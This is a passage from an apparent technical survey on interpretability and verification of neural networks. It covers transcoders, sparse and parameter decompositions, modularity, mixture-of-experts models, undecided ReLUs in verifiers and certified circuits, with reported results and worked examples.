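3. For each pair of features, multiply the earlier one's activation by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. An activation of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6.
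4. Remove nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence from input to output avoids the error nodes, which represent the unexplained part of the computation. In an 18-layer model, the share was 37 percent with one transcoder per layer and 61 percent with a cross-layer version, whose 10 million features can each write to several layers. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

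Individual neurons already show some of the structure that transcoders find. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In late layers, such features typically accounted for about half of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's response to small changes less well.

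They also built a replacement from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear correction to their combined output. This replacement reconstructed activations less accurately than a transcoder but preserved the model's predictions better. However, neurons were much worse at isolating specific word pairs. The best transcoder feature for a pair responded to that pair in 76 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

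So the neurons of late layers may be better units than superposition suggests, although each of them still reads thousands of numbers.

### Making the influences sparse

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, also try to reduce the connections. They train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP block and another on its output. Each has 32 active features at a time, so on any one word at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of input and output features can have an influence between them. The Jacobian is the table of these influences, and each entry is the rate at which an output feature changes as an input feature changes. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on the absolute size of the entries.

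The penalty greatly reduced the number of large influences and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Influences were sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so training seems to produce some of this structure. The entries describe the effects of small changes, but they predicted the effect of a large change almost exactly for 97.7 percent of pairs.

With 32 incoming connections per unit, the backward search could handle circuits of about ten units. But the method covers one MLP block at a time, and it makes entries small but not exactly zero. Thirty influences of 0.01 can add up to 0.3, enough to change an answer. The set of active features also differs from word to word, so a feature with few sources on each input may have many across all inputs, which matters for a global query.

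### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition works on a network's weights. The attribution-based version, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), looks for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are rarely needed together. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method quickly runs out of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller components, each reading one direction and writing one direction within a single weight matrix. It also replaces the fixed number of active components with a learned estimate of which components matter on each input, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

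The successor by Bushnaq and colleagues tests these estimates more strictly. A second network assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, and a piece with importance 0 may take any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths, so two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important.

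There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and ones chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. Training penalizes changes in the output, the total importance, pieces that are important too often, and any part of the original weights that the pieces leave out.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and on average 205 at each position in the text. In a separate set of runs, they varied the number available from half to four times this amount, and the number in use stayed at around 6,500 to 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew with the number available. The decomposition's stable count is some evidence that the count reflects the model and not just the researchers' settings.

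Keeping all the pieces raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the important ones raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute. The adversarial test also succeeded only in part. With 20 steps of optimization, the adversary changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. With 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so some supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal in some combinations.

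The 205 pieces at one position have about 5 × 10^61 subsets, too many to search exhaustively. Each piece also reads from and writes to dense directions, so even a few pieces can have many connections.

### Factoring the weights into sparse matrices

Yan and colleagues' Sparse Weight Decomposition produces connections that are exactly zero. It approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices, with a row of new units between them. Suppose four inputs connect to four outputs and all 16 weights are 1. One new unit can add the inputs and send the total to every output, which takes only eight connections.

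Given a limit on the number of nonzero entries, the method minimizes the squared difference between the outputs of W and AB on activations sampled from text. Another version needs no text and compares the weights directly. With the limit set to a quarter of the number of entries in W, the difference between W and AB was 37 percent of the size of W for the version without text and 42 percent for the version with text. But the version with text preserved the model's predictions better, because its errors were in directions that rarely appear in the activations.

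Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, leaving about 27 million of the 85 million weights nonzero. The loss was 3.90. Retraining only the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as a model trained with sparse weights from the start, and took less than 1 percent as much text as training that model. But, as with the further training that made GPT-2's attention sparse, the circuits in the retrained model may not match those in the original.

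On single matrices, the method needed fewer connections than transcoders to preserve or disrupt a behaviour, in models with up to 27 billion weights. In a test on GPT-2, it also beat two exact factorizations with dense units. However, each dense unit in that test has 3,840 connections by construction, so counting connections favours sparse factors.

The graph is still too dense for exhaustive search. In one GPT-2 experiment, each matrix had about 767 middle units. If a matrix kept the same share of its weights as in the full replacement, each unit would have nearly 1,000 incoming and outgoing connections in total. With several hundred incoming connections per unit, the backward search could handle circuits of only about six units.

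### A good replacement can be a wrong description

Finding the sparse description is NP-hard in Sparse Weight Decomposition, and so is learning a sparse dictionary in general. The methods therefore use heuristics, which are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

A better search would not be enough, because the wrong description can score best. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features scored better on the usual objective than the best dictionary with the true number of features, two.

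The training objective can also keep a feature from activating where it should. If a model represents both "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", a correct description has two active features on the word "short". A dictionary can use just one, with the same reconstruction, by building the first letter into the feature for "short". The feature for words starting with S then doesn't activate on that word, as Chanin and colleagues observed in Gemma 2 2B. A spelling circuit would look smaller on this input, but a circuit for all words starting with S would need an extra unit for each exception. The objective can therefore change the structural parameters that the theorems use.

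An autoencoder can explain much of the variance in its data while missing almost all of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained several kinds of autoencoder on it. Two kinds explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Another kind recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. Researchers can't check recovery this way in a language model, because nobody knows its true directions.

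Readable features also do not show whether a decomposition reflects the model or the objective that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues also froze parts of some autoencoders at random values and trained the remaining parts on a real model. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give this kind of uncertainty as a reason to study models trained with sparse weights, which avoid it because the weights are already the units.

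An algorithm from the complexity results can answer a query exactly for the replacement network but wrongly for the original. Suppose an output is on when its total reaches 2, and a circuit gives 2.1 in the replacement but 1.9 in the original. The circuit is then sufficient only in the replacement. An error bound of 0.05 would have ruled this out, but the errors reported for these methods are mostly averages, which don't guarantee a small error on a particular input or circuit.

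### What survives the error

An inexact description can still be useful, because the part it leaves out may not affect the behaviour in question. The share of variance that a part accounts for is a poor guide to its importance. The survey describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that strongly affect the model's choice of words, accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 percent.

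Reconstruction error therefore does not reliably show whether a reconstruction preserves what matters, so researchers have to test behaviour directly.

Interventions provide such tests. Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition to rewrite by hand the part of their model that predicts emotions, and the model changed as they expected. Yan and colleagues used one unit of a sparse factorization to edit the original dense GPT-2. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the model's preference for "down" over "left", and it barely affected seven unrelated prompts. The edit had fewer side effects than one based on a random unit. In a separate test, removing one unit from an attention head redirected most of the head's attention to the first word.

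A successful edit does not show that the description behind it is right, as with the edits that researchers sent across bridges from sparse models to dense ones. On one fact-editing test, the partly random autoencoders did as well as the trained ones (0.73 against 0.72). But on indirect object identification, autoencoders with random feature directions did much worse. A successful edit is better evidence for a description when random directions fail the same test.

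An edit can also succeed without any decomposition. In the test on "up" and "down", Yan and colleagues got the best results from an edit based directly on the model's activations for that prompt. The survey cites comparisons in which prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than dictionary features did.

A query can tolerate more error in the replacement when its answer is easier to check in the original model. If we use the replacement to predict that changing some direction will change the output, we can confirm the prediction with one run of the original. But if an algorithm proves that the replacement has no circuit smaller than 12 units, extending that result to the original takes more than a single run. It requires a bound on the error that holds for every circuit smaller than 12 units.

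## Modularity

It is easier to prove that a network has no smaller circuit if one can settle the question for each part of the network separately. Networks that allow this are modular in some sense, but researchers use the word for three different properties:

- Clustering means that units form groups with many or strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) calls this structural modularity.
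- Specialization means that each part serves one function, such as grammar or arithmetic.
- A narrow interface means that each part passes little information to the others. The interface is the set of values that one module passes to another, and its size is the number of bits it takes to write them down.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. *dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* concludes that a notion of specialization based on structural modularity is probably too simple. The size of the interface matters most for how much work a circuit search takes.

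### Fifty modules in a chain

Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units in a chain of 50 modules. Each module has 20 units and passes a 10-bit value to the next. The network has 2^1000 subsets of units, or about 10^301. We can find the minimum sufficient circuit on a given input by using the layer-by-layer search for narrow networks on modules instead of layers. For each module, the search runs every subset of units on each value that can reach the module, and records the fewest units needed for each outgoing value.

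An interface has at most 2^10 values and a module has 2^20 subsets, so each module takes at most 2^30 runs. The whole search takes about 50 × 2^30 runs, or 5.4 × 10^10, and finishes in less than a minute at a billion runs per second.

With M modules of s units and interfaces of b bits, the bound is M × 2^(s+b). The local query is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in module size and interface size together. The connections inside a module can be as dense as we like. But if the ten numbers had 8 bits each, one module would take up to 2^100 runs, or about 10^30. Two modules of 500 units would take about 10^153 runs even with a 10-bit interface. (Treewidth extends the same idea from chains to trees.)

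Narrow interfaces also make it easier to find circuits that work on every input, which otherwise takes a great deal of computation. For each module, we can find the smallest subset of components that reproduces the module's output on all 2^10 incoming values. This again takes at most 2^30 runs per module, if the first module also reads ten bits. Joining the 50 subsets gives a circuit that matches the network on every input. This circuit may be larger than necessary, because some interface values may never occur and later modules may ignore some differences between values.

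### Why clusters and specialists are not enough

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) measures clustering by squaring every weight in a matrix and computing the share of the total that lies inside clusters. A score of 1 means no connections cross between clusters. With k clusters of equal size, random weights score about 1/k.

Clusters with a high score can still have a wide interface between them. Suppose a layer has two clusters, each with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, and every weight is 1 within a cluster and 0.1 between clusters. The squared weights add up to 500,000 within clusters and 5,000 between them, so the score is 0.99. But every output unit still receives 500 inputs from the other cluster. If all inputs are 1, those 500 contribute 50 to a total of 550, which can easily change whether a unit is on. Even if each input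 is a single bit, the interface has 2^500 possible values.

Specialization reduces the search only by letting us ignore some units. If a task used just one of four groups of 250 units, the number of subsets would fall from 2^1000 to 2^250, or about 10^75. That is still far too many to search, unless the group divides into smaller parts with narrow interfaces.

### Additive models

A neural additive model applies a separate small network to each input feature and adds up the results. Its output is f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ), where β₀ is a constant and each fᵢ is a network that takes only feature i as input. A binary classifier of this kind predicts the positive class when f(x) ≥ 0. The subnetworks share no inputs, and each passes a single number to the rest of the model.

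Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction, meaning the fewest features that guarantee it when fixed. The other features may vary within a small range around their given values. The algorithm first uses a verifier to work out how far each subnetwork's output could fall if its feature varied:

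| Feature | Contribution now | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

In this invented example, β₀ is 0 and the total is 7, so the answer is yes. If every feature varies, the total can fall by 13 and the answer can change. If A is fixed, the total can fall by at most 7, so it stays at zero or above and A alone is a sufficient reason. A greedy search that frees A first can then free neither B nor C, so it returns both, even though A alone is a smaller sufficient reason.

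Ranking works because the total fall is the sum of the individual falls, so replacing a fixed feature with one that has a larger possible fall never weakens the guarantee. The algorithm needs only bounds on the falls that are tight enough to rank the features. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top features to fix. For n features, this takes about log n verifier calls on the whole model, compared with up to 2^n in an ordinary network.

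The number of calls on each subnetwork grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so features with nearly equal falls take longer to rank. Each call can also be hard, since verification is NP-hard even for a network with one input if its depth is unlimited. At a fixed depth, however, a one-input network has only polynomially many linear regions, about 10^4 for two hidden layers of 100 units. One could therefore compute every fall exactly and find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time. (This last step is an inference from the region bound, not a theorem in the paper.)

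On three standard datasets, Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with greedy searches that guarantee only that no feature can be dropped.

| Dataset | Features in new explanation | Features in best greedy explanation | Time for new method | Time for fastest greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 635 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 146 s |

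The new method was slower on the home-loan data, but it solved a harder problem. Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check was much faster, taking 5 to 7 seconds. However, only 31 percent of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25 percent of those for the home-loan data were sufficient.

Additive models get this structure by excluding interactions between features, so they cannot compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Language models depend on interactions between words almost everywhere, so an additive model could not simply replace one.

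### Simple parts that make a hard whole

An ensemble combines the votes of several models. Each model passes on only one bit, an even narrower interface than in an additive model. Yet in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that many queries about ensembles are intractable even when the models are tiny. The table covers the query that asks whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

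| Parts | Structural parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, linear models or neural networks | Size of the largest part | Hard even at a constant size |
| Linear models | Number of parts | Hard with two |
| Decision trees | Number of trees | XP, but not FPT under a standard conjecture |
| Decision trees with a constant number of leaves | Number of trees | FPT |
| Neural networks | Number of parts | Hard with one |

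The proof for two linear models uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 12. One model outputs yes if the chosen numbers add up to at least 12, and the other if they add up to at most 12, so both output yes only for 3 and 9. Each model is easy to understand by itself, but finding an input that satisfies both means solving the subset-sum problem. The problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because otherwise a table of the sums reached so far gives the answer quickly. Limited precision would therefore help here too.

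For an ensemble of decision trees, an algorithm can list every way to choose one leaf from each tree and discard contradictory choices. With k trees of m leaves each, there are m^k choices. Five trees with 100 leaves each give 10^10 choices, while 50 trees with ten leaves each give 10^50, although both ensembles have 500 leaves. A few large trees are therefore easier to analyze than many small ones. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree.

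The trees in an ensemble are hard to separate because they read the same inputs. If two trees test the same feature, an algorithm cannot choose a leaf in each tree independently, because both leaves must be consistent with the same value of that feature. Shared inputs are therefore part of the interface between a model's parts, and an additive model has no shared inputs.

A local circuit query can be easy on the same ensemble because the input is fixed, so there is no need to find one input that works for every network. With 50 neural networks of 20 hidden units each, we can test all 2^20 subsets of each network's hidden units and record the fewest units that produce a yes vote and the fewest that produce a no vote. We then solve the query by choosing the combination of votes that preserves the majority with the fewest units in total. This takes about 52 million runs. This is an original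 derivation, and it works only because the networks connect only at the inputs and the vote.

### Clusters in ordinary networks

Early research on whether training produces modules looked for clusters in networks. Daniel Filan and colleagues compared pruned image classifiers with shuffled copies. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, they also tested whether pruning alone could explain the clusters, by training networks on random data that left nothing to learn. Pruning made these networks more clusterable, while long training without pruning did not. But the pruned networks were no more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Some networks trained on real images were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, so sparsity explains only part of the clustering.

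*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extended the tests to larger image models from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2021), the trained networks were, under many conditions, significantly more clusterable than random networks with the same weight distribution. A significant difference can still be small. When Golechha and colleagues split an ordinary classifier of small colour photographs into two clusters, its clusterability score was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. They found similarly interconnected clusters in the language model Pythia-70m.

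Other researchers looked for functions directly. In 2020, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained masks to find which weights a network needed for each of several functions. They found that common networks fail to reuse weights when a task calls for the same function in different places. In 2023, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick used pruning to look for subnetworks that perform one part of a larger task. They often found subnetworks that they could remove without destroying the network's performance on the other parts. Neither method measures how much information the weights for a function exchange with the rest of the network.

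### Specialization in language models

The largest recent test is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every MLP neuron, the researchers estimated how much swapping in its activation from the other prompt would affect the answer, then selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest estimated effects.

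Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. The researchers then actually replaced the activations of one task's neurons and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks from other domains. The pattern varied between domains:

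| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-2 served as a baseline because it can represent the words in these prompts but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is less likely to explain the result.

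These are strong measurements of specialization, but they don't show how large the interface is. The neurons for the four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, where they read from and write to the same residual stream. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in early layers parse the text and that the reasoning neurons then work on the result. If so, the parsed text is the interface between them, and it could contain a lot of information. In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream holds 65,536 bits at each position if every number has 8 bits.

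Specialization also depends on what counts as a unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks in five models, once from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once from single neurons. They measured how much more performance on a task fell when they removed its own circuit instead of another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points for heads and blocks, depending on how they scored the units, and 29.4 or 26.8 points for neurons.

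However, the neuron circuits varied far more from one example to the next than the circuits of heads and blocks. With one scoring method, units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit when the units were heads and blocks, but only 3.9 percent when they were neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 large components, 14 of them MLP blocks. So the large components look general-purpose, and the specialized neurons may not form a stable module that one could isolate once and reuse for every example.

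The number of modules can be partly the researcher's choice. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model into 10, 15 or 20 groups. With 10 groups, one large group handles programming, and with 20 it splits into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. By contrast, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) finds that parts of a model do not localize skills the way brain regions do. It applies community detection, a method for finding clusters in graphs, to networks that link skills with those parts.

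### Training for separate parts

Brain-inspired modular training tries to produce modules by giving every neuron a position in space and penalizing connections according to their length. Liu, Gan and Tegmark, who developed the method, observe in *Seeing is Believing* (2023) that ordinary training doesn't distinguish between different orderings of the neurons in a layer, so nothing encourages related neurons to be near each other. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the other two parts of the method as an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and a step that swaps neurons to shorten their connections.

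Training can encourage modularity by giving each neuron a position and penalizing each connection by its absolute weight times its length. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 then adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. The pressure on a long connection stays constant as its weight shrinks, so training can push the weight all the way to zero and remove the connection from the interface between modules. Liu and colleagues obtained visibly modular networks this way on simple tasks, including symbolic formulas and small algorithmic datasets. These networks come closest to having narrow interfaces, but the tasks are far simpler than predicting text. An interface with few connections can still carry many bits if the activations are precise.

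Golechha and colleagues instead rewarded a high cluster score during training. They usually fixed four equal clusters in advance, so the network had to organize its computation around them. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition completely with a perfect score in every component, so the scored matrices had no connections between clusters. A clustered classifier of small colour photographs kept its accuracy above 95 percent for every class. Circuits in the unclustered model contained 61 percent more weights on average than those in the clustered model.

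However, the clusters did not become more specialized. In the photograph classifier, individual clusters were enough to recognize certain classes, such as trucks, but so were arbitrary clusters in an ordinary network. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster could rarely produce the right answer, with or without the special training. A clustered version of the language model Gemma also performed worse than the ordinary version on chemistry problems.

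Whether the interface shrank depends on how close the score came to 1. The score uses squared weights, so the push to shrink a connection between clusters weakens as its weight approaches zero. Training can therefore leave many weak connections, as in the example with a score of 0.99. In the language models, the researchers clustered only the MLP matrices. Attention could still carry information between any two clusters, so even a perfect score there would not have divided the model into separate parts.

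Researchers disagree about how much clustering reduces accuracy. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports little loss for multi-layer perceptrons, whereas *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) finds that a clusterability penalty damages accuracy and fails to give modules meaningful roles. The latter paper proposes making modules compete during training. Sparse competition forces each module to be usable by itself, while without sparsity the modules still specialize but rely on one another. Sparse competition may therefore do more to narrow the interface between modules, since a module that works alone depends less on the others.

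Another method arranges units on a map and encourages an orderly layout. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that adding a small term to the training loss brings the units of a circuit closer together, but leaves individual neurons as mixed in meaning as before. This would make a circuit easier to find, but it doesn't limit how many connections enter or leave it.

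### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have modules by design. In each layer, they replace the MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The purpose is usually to save computation, but the division into experts may also make a model easier to interpret.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well single neurons could detect 58 concepts in 12 models. Neurons in experts usually detected a concept better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. A mixture with 7 billion weights, 1 billion active on each token, beat a dense 7-billion-weight model from the same family. Part of the advantage may come from the router, because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. The experts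 had narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

Experts correspond only roughly to subjects. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight for its expert. They selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for different subjects and about 6 percent for random selection. For a typical subject, between 13 and 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons selected only for that subject. But most experts contained neurons for several subjects, so removing an expert would usually affect more than one subject.

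Training can make groups of experts more independent. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a model of the same name with 14 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active on each token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token. During training, the experts for all tokens in a document must come from a shared pool of, for example, 32 experts. Documents on similar subjects come to use similar pools, even without subject labels. The pool size varies at random during training so that the model also works with larger or smaller groups.

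After training, they kept only the most useful experts for each subject and tested the reduced model. Keeping a quarter of the experts cost EMO about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for an ordinary mixture trained on the same data. Keeping an eighth cost 3 points, compared with 15. With all experts in place, EMO was slightly worse on most tests:

| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
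| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five text-generation tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO's experts form groups that work without most of the other experts, which is a stronger property than a high cluster score. The group for a subject is in effect a very large circuit that nearly preserves performance. But each expert still reads and writes the full residual stream, so the interfaces inside the group are as wide as in the full model. Keeping a quarter of the experts leaves a quarter of the expert neurons to search. In a model with 100,000 expert neurons, this would reduce the number of subsets from 2^100,000 to 2^25,000.

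*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a mixture of experts designed for interpretability. MoE-X limits how many neurons are active inside each expert, and its router is designed to select the experts with the sparsest activations. It predicted text better than GPT-2 and scored higher on interpretability than sparse autoencoders. These changes make the active neurons fewer and easier to describe, but they do not limit how much information an expert can write to the residual stream.

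For a local query, a search could skip every expert that the router did not select, which in EMO would leave about 6 percent of the experts in each layer. However, removing a neuron changes the residual stream, which can cause a later router to select different experts and bring new units into the computation. The search would have to hold the routing fixed or include the router in each module's interface.

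## Undecided ReLUs and linear regions

The structural parameters so far describe a network or a circuit. The next one also depends on which inputs a query covers, and neural network verification software already relies heavily on it.

A region of inputs might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel. Within the region, a ReLU whose incoming sum is always positive is always on and passes the sum along, while one whose sum is always negative is always off. A ReLU that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others is undecided.

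Once we choose a state for every undecided ReLU, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the largest output among the inputs that fit the choice. With k undecided ReLUs there are at most 2^k choices, so checking a claim about the region takes at most 2^k linear programs, each solvable in polynomial time. The check is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in k, whatever the network's depth, width or number of inputs.

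### Two undecided neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). Its output is p − 2q, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. Both neurons are undecided, so there are four cases:

| p | q | Inputs that fit | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
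| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The claim is true. If we consider only inputs between 0.6 and 1, both neurons are always on, so one linear program is enough. Larger regions leave more ReLUs undecided, as the experiments in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) also show.

With k = 20 there are about a million cases, which take 17 minutes at a thousand linear programs per second. With k = 1,000 there are about 10^301 cases.

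### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

Verifiers rarely check every case, because they can often rule out many at once by bounding the output. The crudest bound treats each neuron separately. In the example, p is at most 1 and q is at least 0, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the output. That bound is too loose to prove the claim.

A better method bounds each undecided ReLU above and below with straight lines. Over this range of inputs, p never exceeds (x + 1)/2. For q, any line through its switching point with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a slope of 1/4 gives q ≥ (x − 0.5)/4. The output is then at most (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, but this bound is still too loose.

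The verifier now splits on p. If p is off, x is at most 0, so q is off too and the output is 0. If p is on, then p = x, and a slope of 1/2 for q gives an output of at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so two cases are enough. This procedure, called branch and bound, keeps splitting the cases the verifier can't yet settle, and it needs 2^k cases only in the worst case.

Computing the exact range of a neuron deep in a network can be as hard as answering the original query, so verifiers use ranges that are guaranteed to contain the true range but may be wider. As a result, they count some ReLUs as undecided even though those ReLUs never switch. Tighter bounds reduce k without changing the network.

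The count also depends on how the network is written. A neuron that is always on outputs its sum z. If z varies between 1 and 3, we can replace the neuron with ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, which also equals z but has two undecided ReLUs. Relusplitter uses this general method to make networks harder to verify, turning decided neurons into undecided ones without changing the network's function.

### What verifiers can handle

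The best recent evidence on scale comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its main track had 3,373 queries, and for each one the verifier had to prove a property over an input region or find a counterexample. The winner, α-β-CROWN, bounds ReLUs with lines, adjusts the slopes by gradient methods and splits on undecided units. It settled 3,164 queries, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code, came a close second.

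| Networks | Weights | Settled by the winner | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | about 2 minutes |
| Sentence classifiers, 128 ReLUs | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Photo classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Photo classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 100 seconds |
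| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |

The collision-avoidance queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 winner typically took about two seconds per query. On the 200-class photo classifier, most of its proofs took 20 to 40 seconds.

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a query is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries let only a few pixels change. Splitting also matters a great deal. On the sentence classifiers, a deliberately simple tool that computed bounds without splitting found as many counterexamples as the winner, but it found only 161 proofs, while the winner found 418.

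Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, partly because of a late programming error, and the winner had one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries on the vision transformers. But it was wrong ten times elsewhere, and few of these queries have known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

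No tool proved that any queried property held for the competition's binarized traffic-sign classifiers, although the winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries. These networks have about a million weights or more, so the algorithms for narrow binarized networks would not apply to them.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues used α-β-CROWN to certify circuits with three kinds of guarantee. Input robustness means that a circuit matches the full network, within a tolerance, throughout a region of inputs. Patching robustness means that it still matches when the ablated units take any values they could reach in that region. The third guarantee is minimality, which has the four grades from quasi-minimal to smallest of all.

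To test input robustness, they ran two versions of the same greedy search. One removed a unit if the circuit still matched the network on sampled inputs, and the other removed it only if the verifier proved that the circuit still matched throughout the region. The units were neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors applied across an image) for the other datasets. They built 100 circuits per dataset with each version.

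| Dataset | Units, sampling | Units, proof | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
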